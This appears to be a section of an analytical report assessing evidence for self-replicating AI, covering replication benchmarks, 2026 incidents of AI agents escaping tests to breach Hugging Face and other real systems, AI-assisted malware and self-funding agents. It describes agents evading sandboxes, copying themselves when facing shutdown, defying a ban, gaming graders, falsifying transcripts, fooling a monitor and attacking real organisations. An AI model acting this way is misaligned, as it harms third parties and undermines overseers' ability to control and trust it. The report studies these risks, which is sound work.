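An AI that escaped would have to do much more than install software. UK AISI's *RepliBench* divides the process into four capabilities: obtaining the model's weights, installing the model on new computers, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping the copies running while avoiding human control. The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families. In one task, the agent signs up for a cloud computing account and passes simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it tries to get a model's weights past security measures of varying strength. In a third, it tries to fool an identity check with a fake selfie and a matching ID card.

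The best model in the 2025 tests scored above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of the 20 on their hardest versions. The measure was "pass@10", the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which is easier to satisfy than it may sound. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

and this exceeds 50 percent once p is above 6.7 percent. For a program that can keep trying, one success in ten may be enough. It would not be enough if a failed attempt alerted somebody, as a clumsy attempt to steal weights from an AI company might.

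The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency. They had more trouble setting up copies that would keep running and getting past realistic defenses around the weights. All of them failed the identity check, although UK AISI expected better image generators to change that soon. UK AISI concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication at the time but were improving rapidly.

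UK AISI argues that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate on its own, and that a model that can do them all might still fail to combine them. The first claim has two weak points. A low score doesn't always mean a lack of ability, because some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or claimed to have finished when they had done nothing. There are also ways to replicate that don't require every task. For example, an agent that hijacks somebody else's computer doesn't need a bank account or an ID card.

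### Copying without being asked

Pan and colleagues gave models a task unrelated to self-copying, in an environment where they could find out that people intended to shut them down. In some trials, the model copied itself to another device without being told to. These trials are weak evidence of how often, if at all, models would do this in ordinary use, because the researchers built the situation to find out whether it would happen.

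In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to create a more ordinary situation by putting agents in charge of an online service. The service ran on a cluster, a group of servers whose software starts or stops instances of a program on command. Each agent had to keep the service's response time below 50 milliseconds as demand rose and fell. Nobody told it to replicate, but adding instances of its own service was the obvious solution.

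The researchers tested 21 models and counted how often each made more copies than the job required. The table gives some of the results, with ten trials for each model.

| Model | Trials with too many copies | Total copies made |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38 |
| o4-mini | 60% | 32 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 80% | 38 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 66 |

Claude Sonnet 4 made two copies per trial, which was enough to fix the problem. GPT-4o usually made similarly few, but one trial probably accounted for about 20 of its 38 copies. Models that reasoned before acting were less likely to make too many copies. Qwen3-32B did so in 80 percent of trials with reasoning and 100 percent without it, a difference of only two trials.

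In another version, Zhang and colleagues forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources, which conflicted with the instruction to keep the service fast. Under this ban, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no copies. The share of trials in which o4-mini made any copies fell from 90 to 20 percent, while Qwen3-32B without reasoning still made copies in 90 percent of trials. Claude Sonnet 4, which never made more copies than the task required in the main test, made two copies in every trial despite the ban.

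Zhang and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that more than half of the agents showed "a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication". They define self-replication as an agent copying its weights, code and software environment to other machines, but in this test the agent gave the cluster a command and the cluster's software made the copies. The owner had also given the agent permission to add instances. The study is better evidence that agents order more computing power than they need, and that some do so even when told not to. This isn't an attempt to escape, but it is a problem for anyone who lets an agent manage servers.

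### Breaking in first

In May 2026 Palisade Research tested whether models could also break into the target computer. The researchers planted security flaws in the targets and told the models to replicate. According to The Decoder, they did not tell the models what the flaws were.

In Palisade's test, the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B copied itself from a computer in the United States to one in Canada, then to Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each country. Each successful step took about 50 minutes. The basic Fudan test ended with a single copy, but in Palisade's test a copy made another copy. Qwen therefore met all three requirements for copying itself, at least in the environment Palisade had prepared.

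That environment included hardware that could run the model. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the 27-billion-parameter model take up about 54 gigabytes. Compressed versions are smaller, but a target machine still needs far more memory than most household devices have.

The most widely reported result was a rise in the success rate from 6 to 81 percent within a year. A commentator quoted by Live Science says this was the improvement in Anthropic's models, and that OpenAI's went from 0 to 33 percent. Live in the Future attributes the 81 percent to Claude Opus 4.6, so the 6 percent presumably belongs to an older Claude model. These figures measure how well the models could break into a computer and install another model, Qwen, there. Some accounts call them self-replication rates, but Claude and GPT models don't have access to their own weights.

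The rise still matters because a program spreading by itself would need the same skills. Palisade's researchers attribute the rise to general progress in hacking and coding. If they are right, developers could make models better at replication without training them for it.

The worm that Guan, Blanchard and colleagues described in June 2026 also had to find its own way into each machine. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter about AI research, gives success rates for what appears to be the same worm. It found a weakness about 80 percent of the time. When it had found one, it managed to exploit it about 53 percent of the time, and after that it copied itself successfully 88 percent of the time. The chance of completing all three steps is

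0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88 ≈ 0.37

The middle step limits the worm most. The overall success rate would rise from 37 percent to about 70 percent if every attack on a known weakness succeeded, but only to about 42 percent if copying never failed. The researchers had also given the worm ready-made tools for copying itself, so its 88 percent success rate at that step is probably higher than it would be without them. An overall rate of 37 percent would be high enough for rapid spread if vulnerable machines were common and copies lasted long enough. But the worm ran in an isolated virtual network, where the researchers decided how common vulnerable machines were.

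### Running a model on cheap devices

Palisade's targets could run a fairly large model, which most devices on the internet can't do. Anthropic's experiments in October 2026 addressed this problem. The company tested parts of the process separately, and much of the criticism of its report is about whether those parts would work together.

In one experiment, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to set up inference on hardware it had no ready-made instructions for. According to Tom's Hardware, it succeeded on eight of nine types, including Apple computers, ordinary servers and Google's specialized AI chips. Michael Bailey, the worm researcher at Georgia Tech, told Engadget that malware able to run on many kinds of device is not new. Mirai did, but people had to prepare a version for each type of chip. He thinks an AI doing this work would be new, though he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated it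 "in a compelling way". He expects AI to make attacks cheaper, but not to make new kinds of attack possible.

For another experiment, Anthropic bought 15 Android TV boxes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that each cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory. No single box could hold the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, so the researchers divided it among the boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens per second. According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, the former British cybersecurity chief, did not consider getting a small model to work on inexpensive televisions a security crisis.

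Speed is a serious obstacle. Anthropic estimated that, on such boxes, Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours to set up inference on a new host, and Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours. At Gemma's speed of 0.39 tokens per second, its time corresponds to 100,000 to 210,000 tokens spent reading code, trying commands and correcting mistakes. Ordinary malware can start running within seconds on the types of device its author expected.

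Anthropic also considered a botnet the size of Kimwolf, with two million devices. If every 15 devices ran one copy of Gemma, the botnet would run about 133,000 copies, but its total computing power for inference would equal only roughly 40 H100s, chips that AI companies use by the thousand. Tom's Hardware adds that infecting that many devices would take agents about 6,300 years of work, even at 28 hours per device.

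That last figure makes growth look slower than it would be, because every new copy can help make the next ones. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one infected device would become more than two million in nine weeks, after 21 doublings.

People would remove some, however. Anthropic's researchers point out that when internet providers notified customers with Mirai infections and quarantined their connections, 92 percent of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 percent without notification, according to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*. If removals happen at random, 92 percent in 14 days means that an infection lasts about 5.5 days on average. A model that needs all 15 of its boxes stops working when it loses the first one, which would happen after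 an average of

5.5 days / 15 ≈ 9 hours

Even without notification, the average would be about 17 hours. Both are far less than the 71 hours that Gemma would need, at best, to prepare a new host. A replicator set up exactly as in Anthropic's experiment would therefore die out. To survive, it would need better hardware or spare boxes that could take over from lost ones. Anthropic notes that a real replicator could use more powerful devices and would not have to put a model on every device it infected. It might keep growing with those changes, but the TV box experiment didn't test them.

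### Eight emulated devices

Anthropic tested whether an AI agent could spread from device to device on a network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. A firewall kept the experiment off the internet. The researchers put the agent on one computer and told it to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working model there.

GLM-5.2 completed the task on all eight devices in four of five trials and reached seven devices in the fifth. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without its help. Smaller models could do individual steps but lost track when attempting the whole task. They could ask a larger model for help but didn't use that option well.

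Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system project Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, wrote that this experiment "was engineered to succeed". He objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the agents, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target devices required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) says he concluded that there was no self-replication, hacking or agency.

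Kurtzer is right about the first two points. GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, because it stayed on its own server and installed a much smaller model on the devices. An agent also doesn't have to hack a device that lets anyone in. His third point is less convincing. GLM-5.2 carried out a long series of steps without a person approving each one, and it worked toward a goal, though the researchers had set it. But it was never independent, because Anthropic ran the server and could have stopped it.

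Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, made a similar criticism in a post quoted in Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026). He called the work interesting engineering but said it was "not yet" evidence that AI worms could spread in the real world. His employer competes with Anthropic, but anyone can check his objections against Anthropic's description of the experiment.

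Anthropic had already acknowledged most of these limits. According to The Dispute Index, Anthropic's report says that the result is an upper bound on real-world success because the devices were open, and that the directing model ran elsewhere because the emulated devices were too small for it. The critics and the company largely agree about what happened but disagree about whether it justifies a warning that small models may be months away from replicating on household devices.

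Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, takes the warning more seriously. According to Geo News, he told reporters that he was troubled by the idea of a worm that could improvise ways to take over devices, and that such a program might be hard to contain if it didn't depend on a central service. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, treated the report as a reminder to watch for when models become capable enough, according to The Dispute Index.

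Anthropic's finding that small models couldn't complete the sequence seems to conflict with Palisade's. Five months earlier, Qwen 3.6 27B had copied itself across three borders in Palisade's test. It is slightly larger than the Gemma model in the TV boxes and far smaller than GLM-5.2. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap in results. Palisade's target computers could run the model, while Anthropic asked for a working model on each of seven more devices that imitated weak Android hardware. The tests may also have used different small models. Either way, a model's size doesn't determine whether it can replicate, since the same model may succeed on powerful servers and fail on household devices.

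### Notes for later copies

Anthropic also tested whether copies could benefit from what earlier copies had learned. A model tried to set up inference and left notes for its successors, which read them before trying it themselves. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 45 percent to 84 percent by the fifth generation.

This is the closest any of these experiments came to inherited learning. How much the later instances learned depends partly on how similar their tasks were. If each generation worked on the same hardware as the one before, the notes might have contained little more than the commands that had worked. Those commands would still be useful to a worm that kept finding the same model of TV box, but less useful on a device no copy had seen.

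Luck may also explain part of the rise, because Nolan's wording, "as high as 84%", suggests that this was the best of several results. But luck alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 39 percentage points unless there were very few trials.

Bailey told Engadget that an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to change its behavior as some worms do, and that Anthropic had not attempted this. The notes experiment suggests that retraining isn't always necessary. Notes can keep a model from repeating mistakes, but they can't give it abilities it lacks, so they won't make a small model as capable as GLM-5.2.

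The instances in this experiment did not spread by themselves. Anthropic tested the notes separately from the spread across eight devices. Nobody has shown a chain of copies that improves as it moves through a network.

### Anthropic's forecast for the end of 2026

Anthropic has forecast when a model small enough for cheap devices will be as capable as GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model that completed the sequence. The researchers looked at how quickly small models had improved on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability that combines many benchmarks. If that rate continued, a model with about 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. The researchers call this a rough estimate, according to the Dispute Index.

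News reports often left out some of the conditions. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* says that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving. But in the passage that Digital Trends quotes, Anthropic's researchers gave that date only for when small models would "match this capability level", and wrote that small replicators "may be possible soon after".

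A small model with the same index score as GLM-5.2 might still fail at replication. The index covers many kinds of task, and a small model could catch up on most of them while remaining worse at long sequences of commands, where the small models failed. GLM-5.2 succeeded only on devices with no login, so a small model that equaled it would still have to get into protected devices. It would also be very slow on cheap devices.

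The forecast could also be too cautious. It concerns models small enough to run on weak devices, but a replicator could look for powerful servers instead. Palisade's Qwen had already copied itself between such machines. Chris Canal of EquiStamp would have expected serious cause for worry to come about six months later than Anthropic expects, but he told Engadget that Anthropic's researchers "very well could be making better predictions" because they probably know about unpublished work.

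### What the researchers supplied

The table divides replication into four parts and shows who provided each one. It leaves out RepliBench, which tests the skills separately. "AI" means the model did that part itself, in a harness that people built.

| Test | Decision to copy | Way into the target | Installing the copy | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University, basic tests, 2024 and 2025 | researchers | researchers gave access | AI | researchers |
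| Shanghai AI Laboratory (*Agent Matrix*), 2025 | AI | researchers gave access | cluster software, on the AI's command | researchers |
| Palisade, Qwen chain, 2026 | researchers | AI, using planted flaws | AI | researchers |
| Guan and colleagues' worm, 2026 | researchers | AI | AI, with ready-made tools | researchers' virtual network |
| Anthropic, nine types of hardware, 2026 | researchers | researchers gave access | AI | researchers |
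| Anthropic, 15 TV boxes, 2026 | researchers | researchers owned the boxes | researchers | researchers' TV boxes |
| Anthropic, eight emulated devices, 2026 | researchers | researchers required no login | AI, but it installed a smaller model | researchers, including a separate server for GLM-5.2 |

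## What has been found on real networks

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several real organizations, and criminals began running attacks in which AI models chose many of the steps. Each case matches part of the claim. Which part depends on whether the program started a copy of itself, where the AI model was running, and who could have stopped it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

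The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began with a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its models' usual safeguards and was running them in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI, the agents used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. The research model was behind most of the activity.

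The trouble had started two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in a training run couldn't open the online files it needed. It tried and failed to reach the internet through a server that supplied agents with software packages, but it left a file there. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, wrote a note on the same server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board that OpenAI hadn't planned.

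By early July, agents had gained administrator access to the server and overloaded it. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, made some fixes and resumed its tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave notes and had reached the internet.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the test, so they looked for ways to fool the grading software. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging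 Face mainly to learn how this software worked.

The group grew from one agent to 1,200 within days because OpenAI was launching agents, not because they copied themselves. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test, and the numbers on the board rose as it launched more on 10 and 11 July. It also started both agents in a case that looks like parent and child. The first agent, which set up the board, named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. About ten hours later a second agent with the same task arrived, took a similar name and received the first one's research. The second agent became the first one's designated successor and gave out hundreds of assignments.

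Neither OpenAI's summary of the incident nor METR's main findings mention an agent copying model weights or starting another agent. The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's systems, gained administrator access to some of them and downloaded four private collections of code. The models that generated those commands were running in OpenAI's test environment. An agent can control a computer without its model running there, just as a person can log in to an office computer from home.

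The agents did learn from one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results the others could use, and new agents could read what earlier ones had found. OpenAI had also trained the research model while the earlier message board existed, which may have taught it that leaving notes was useful. This resembles inherited learning, but OpenAI had launched or trained the agents that benefited, and they were not copies made by earlier agents.

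OpenAI could have stopped the agents but didn't realize what they were doing. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. This was one of several warnings the company missed or failed to act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

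Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had contained the attack and told the police without knowing who was responsible. It knew that the intruder was an AI agent but not which model the agent used. For five days, until OpenAI came forward as the operator, the public knew of a real AI intruder but not who was running it.

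METR's data on the incident lacked a small part of the agents' communication, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale. An unrecorded copy of the weights is therefore possible. But the weights of a leading model probably take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, and a transfer of that size would be much harder to hide than a falsified command.

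In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, the operator, over the incident, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. The attorney general accuses the company of inadequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. OpenAI rejects the accusations.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems, and in August it found a fourth, from January. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. In each test, the model's task was to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of an error in the set-up.

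Anthropic describes what happened in each case:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realized they were real. This may have been lucky, because it usually continued when researchers reran it from earlier points.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon its task and couldn't.
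- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software.

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the most worrying. The model needed an email account to register with PyPI. It tried to pay for a phone number with other people's payment details and looked for cryptocurrency, and when that failed, it found a free email service. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. An AI without an operator would need to obtain money or free services, and Mythos 5 obtained only a free service.

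The package doesn't appear to have copied itself from machine to machine. Mythos 5 uploaded it to PyPI, and the 15 systems that ran it downloaded it from there. Anthropic doesn't report that the package published itself again from those systems. The package was also ordinary software, and installing it didn't install Mythos 5.

The four incidents involved seven runs, each with a single instance of a model working for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. The company had control of the models throughout, but it discovered the January incident only seven months later.

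Models would be safer if they stopped on their own when they reached a real system, but Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers edited the record of its run to make this less plausible, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence that the system was real was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time.

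The four incidents don't include one that UK AISI reported from its own testing of Mythos 5, which Anthropic planned to assess separately.

### A search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. That search missed the January incident because it left out some transcripts that belonged in the group. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests, its training runs and other sources. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2 percent), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

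Finding the known incidents was a useful check on the search, though four is a small number. If the search detects each incident with probability q, independently of the others, it finds all four with probability q⁴. For a search that misses one incident in five, q is 0.8, and

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

so it would still pass this check about 41 percent of the time. Using Claude as the reviewer adds another doubt. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's arguments persuaded it that the environment was simulated. The review in the large search did catch that incident.

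The search could find an agent that broke out of a test while Anthropic was running it. Even a more careful reading of the transcripts would miss a copy that someone was running elsewhere from stolen weights, because that copy would leave no transcripts at Anthropic. The search is therefore better evidence about attempts to escape than about copies that have already escaped.

### Agents on government and research sites

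OpenAI's agents also reached government computers. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that one agent read nonpublic files on an internal Australian government server and wrote files to it. Australia opened a forensic investigation. The files would matter for self-replication if they contained a working copy of the agent, which the investigation could establish.

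In October, about 40 agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organization that runs a difficult mathematics benchmark. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian report based on BleepingComputer, says the research company Trajectory Labs had asked the agents for the official answers to benchmark problems that didn't exist. The company had also repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

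Epoch AI set up a decoy for the agents and a channel for them to write to its staff. In three hours it recorded 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages. When Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a local copy of the website, some agents noticed the change and found the real site again. After the researchers blocked direct access, agents tried to reach it through other services.

Trajectory Labs had started these agents and could end the experiment. The agents must still have seemed very hard to stop to Epoch AI, since blocking one route led them to try another, but their persistence is less surprising given their instructions. The case shows that agents can get around barriers their operator has put up, which is worrying, but there is no report that any of these agents copied itself.

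### Malware that calls a language model

In November 2025, Google reported that attackers were using malware that queries a language model while running. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025) names two examples, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. The word "self-evolving" fits the plan for PROMPTFLUX better than what it could do at the time.

PROMPTFLUX tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. Its developer had also written a function that would use Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's code to evade antivirus software. With both parts working, the program would have changed its code as it spread. But in the version Google described, the developer had disabled the function that replaced the old code, and Google judged that the malware was still in development and couldn't yet compromise a victim's device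 or network.

If the function had worked, PROMPTFLUX, unlike ordinary polymorphic malware, could have built each new version from the previous one. Later copies could then have inherited a disguise that fooled antivirus software, and natural selection could have improved the disguises over many copies. Malware might learn across generations this way, but nobody has shown that PROMPTFLUX did.

The program also depended on a model that Google ran. Google says it disabled accounts and other resources connected with the malicious activity it found.

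PROMPTSTEAL used a language model to generate the commands it needed to collect documents from a victim's computer. Google linked it to a Russian state hacking group that was using it against Ukraine. It had an operator and didn't spread by itself. Calling a model during an attack makes software more flexible but has little to do with whether it can copy itself.

### The npm worm

Shai-Hulud, a worm with no AI model in it, is one of the clearest recent examples of self-copying software on real machines. In September 2025, it spread through npm, the main public store of packages for the programming language JavaScript. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the developer's computer for login details. If it found the right ones, it published infected versions of other packages the developer maintained. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised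 packages.

Shai-Hulud counts as self-replicating, since each infected package could infect others in the same way, but it didn't learn. Analysts at the security company Palo Alto Networks suspected that its author had used a language model to write part of it, but that wouldn't make the worm itself an AI.

It is harder to say whether the worm acted without an operator. Nobody had to approve each infection, and its author may have had no way to recall it. But every copy had to pass through npm. GitHub, which owns npm, removed the infected packages and blocked new uploads that contained signs of the worm. No single organization could do the same with Conficker. A new version of Shai-Hulud appeared in November 2025, which suggests somebody was still working on it.

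Shai-Hulud and Mythos 5's package both spread through a public software store. Shai-Hulud copied itself, but no AI directed it. Mythos 5's package came from an AI but was not reported to copy itself. If an AI agent released a package that copied itself as Shai-Hulud did, that would be much closer to the self-replicating, self-learning AI in the claim. But the AI would be copying itself only if each copy of the package also installed the agent.

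### The exploit_agent system

On 16 November 2026, Google reported that criminals had used AI to find and exploit security flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the evidence came from a server its operator had left exposed to the internet. The server held exploit_agent, a system of several AI agents connected to both commercial and locally run models. The system analyzed security updates to popular web applications, identified the flaws they fixed, and wrote and launched attacks on those flaws.

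Some headlines, such as TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, went further than the evidence. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* says Google distinguished what it had seen from attacks that are autonomous at every stage. The server also held data stolen from victims, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google didn't establish that an attack by exploit_agent had led to the theft. Google also didn't name the victims or say how many there were.

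Google's claim of a "first" can only be about criminals and other hostile groups, because OpenAI's agents had already found and exploited flaws in July without anyone directing them. For those groups, it does mark a change. An earlier Google report, summarized in eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, described AI agents that coordinated parts of an attack under human direction.

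Google didn't name the operator of exploit_agent, but there is good evidence that it had one. A configuration file contained comments in Russian, including a note that the AI model keys were for the "exploit_agent pilot", so somebody was apparently trying the system out. The stolen data suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server also held scripts for removing tools that other attackers had left on victims' machines, presumably to keep rivals out.

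The published findings describe exploit_agent attacking other computers from its own server, but not installing itself on them. Its operator could have turned it off, and the companies behind the commercial models could have canceled its keys, although the local models would still have worked. It comes close to the claim in that it ran on real machines outside a test and needed no approval for individual attacks, but it had an operator.

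Many other attackers use AI systems that anyone can download. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using one called ARTEX since at least August against organizations in finance, government, health care and other fields. Kumari reports in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that another attacker adapted a system called PentAGI and used it from late August to early October to look for weaknesses in organizations across Asia. These systems adjust their next steps after a failed attempt. Google found that they work fast but leave traces that make them easier to catch.

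### Stolen access to AI models

A botnet that sends requests to AI models could easily be mistaken for an AI spreading itself. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated a case in which a botnet used leaked login details to send millions of requests to language models in about 24 hours. In cases like this, criminals use the victim's account and often resell the access. Victims' bills have sometimes exceeded $100,000 a day and, in the worst cases, reached $1 million in total.

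These thefts do suggest where an AI without an operator might look for computing power. Suppose the victim pays $25 for every million tokens. A bill of $100,000 then corresponds to 4 billion tokens in a day. The 15 TV boxes in Anthropic's October experiment produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 a day, so matching the stolen account would take

4,000,000,000 / 34,000 ≈ 118,000 groups of 15 boxes

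or nearly 1.8 million boxes. That is almost as many devices as Kimwolf had at its peak. The models behind a commercial account would probably also be much more capable than one that fits on TV boxes.

However, an AI that used a stolen account would be easy to stop once somebody noticed. In Mandiant's case, canceling the login details ended the botnet's access after about a day. To keep going, an AI would have to find new accounts at least as fast as it lost old ones. Stolen access would let it copy only its text files, not the model's weights.

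### Agents that pay for their own servers

Several developers have tried to build software that earns money, rents its own servers and reproduces. These projects are closer to the claim than most malware because their stated aim is independence. Some of the available information about them is advertising. For example, the developer Sigil presents Automaton as a self-replicating AI agent with "No human operator required". In an update on the same page, Sigil reports buying more servers for Conway Cloud, the service Automaton runs on.

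The project with the most detailed test results does not use an AI model. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a group of rented servers that share freely licensed videos. Each server has a Bitcoin wallet and checks every 12 hours how long it can afford to keep running. It then extends its lease, starts a child server or does nothing. A server with less than two days left sends its money to the richest server it can find and lets its lease run out.

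A server can have a child only if it will still be able to pay for enough days afterward. The number of days depends on an inherited value called caution, which ranges from 0.35 to 0.9. The figures that Dogariu and Pouwelse give fit the formula

days required = 60 × (1 + caution)

A server with a caution of 0.5 must keep enough for 90 days, while one with a caution of 0.35 needs enough for only 81 days and can reproduce sooner. Each child inherits its parent's caution with a small random change, and the program moves the value slightly toward 0.5.

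In one test, the researchers provided €10,000, and the group grew to 33 servers before the money ran out on day 153. In another, they simulated an income, and the group stayed between 40 and 80 servers for 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. Servers with low caution reproduced faster when income was high. When the income paused, the researchers saw no survival advantage for cautious servers, although they had expected one.

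These servers fully replicate themselves. A parent rents a new server, installs the code and starts it, and the child can do the same. Natural selection also acts on them, as it did in Tierra, but it can change only one number. The servers could become better at timing their reproduction without gaining any new abilities.

Dogariu and Pouwelse say the group needs no human operator once somebody has started the first server. But every server checks a shared code repository once a minute and installs any changes, so whoever controls the repository can change or shut down the whole group. The researchers say others are developing a system in which the community would vote on changes, which would divide this control among many people but not remove it. The results come from replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market. They show that the rules work when money comes in, but not that real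 users would pay enough.

Spore.fun does use AI agents. Marvin Tong of the Phala Network, a blockchain project, created it as a competition in which each agent has its own cryptocurrency token. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) explains that an agent can have two children once the total value of its tokens reaches a threshold, then 500,000. An agent "dies" if the value falls too far, and its remaining money goes to its parent. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes the agents as operating with limited direct human intervention.

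Spore.fun reached at least three generations. But people decide which agents survive by buying and selling the tokens, and the platform sets the conditions for reproduction. An agent that attracts buyers may do well without being better at surviving on its own. The project is evidence that a platform can breed AI agents with selection, but weaker evidence that the agents could do this without the platform.

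*OpenLife* (2026) reports on AI agents that tried to support themselves on the open internet. Their mass posts got little response, somebody dismissed them as "slop", and some ways of earning money were blocked. In response, the agents wrote less and built relationships with people and other agents. They also learned from one another in a simple way. When one agent exposed a fraudulent job market, the group recorded a warning for the others.

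The OpenLife agents also devised an "Escape Pod" procedure, which allows an encrypted copy of an agent to move to another computer if the group agrees that the agent's original computer has died. This would replace a lost agent without adding to the total, much as Creeper moved between computers in 1971 without multiplying. The procedure could become reproduction if the original agent was still running when the copy started.

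*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that the technology for self-funding, self-copying agents already exists, because some services accept cryptocurrency as payment for AI models and servers. The individual components do seem to exist, but the projects suggest that earning a steady income is harder than finding a way to pay. Without a steady income, the €10,000 test ran out of money for servers after five months, and the OpenLife agents struggled to earn anything. None of these projects provides good evidence of an AI agent that kept reproducing after its makers stopped supporting it.

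### The cases and the four conditions

None of the programs described here meets all four conditions, and no news report up to late November 2026 appears to describe one that does. In the table, "not reported" means the published accounts don't describe it, which is weaker evidence than a clear "no".

| Case | Copies itself | Learns | Acts without an operator | Running now on real machines outside a test |
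|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, 2026 | not reported | partly, through shared notes and OpenAI's training | no, OpenAI ran them | no, but they reached real machines from a test |
| Anthropic's four incidents, 2026 | not reported | not reported | no, Anthropic ran the models | no, but they reached real machines from tests |
| Agents on Epoch AI's website, 2026 | not reported | not reported | no, Trajectory Labs ran them | no, but they reached a real website from a test |
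| PROMPTFLUX, 2025 | attempted | no, though its design might have allowed selection | no, its author was still developing it | no, Google found it in development |
| Shai-Hulud worm, 2025 | yes | no | partly, but GitHub could remove infected packages | it spread on real machines in 2025 |
| exploit_agent, 2026 | not reported | not reported | no, an unnamed operator ran it | yes, when Google found it |
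| Dogariu and Pouwelse's servers, 2026 | yes, in tests | partly, through selection on one number | no, the code repository controls them | no, the results come from replicas |
| Spore.fun | partly, under the platform's rules | partly, through selection by token buyers | no, it depends on the platform and token buyers | it ran on real markets, current state unclear |
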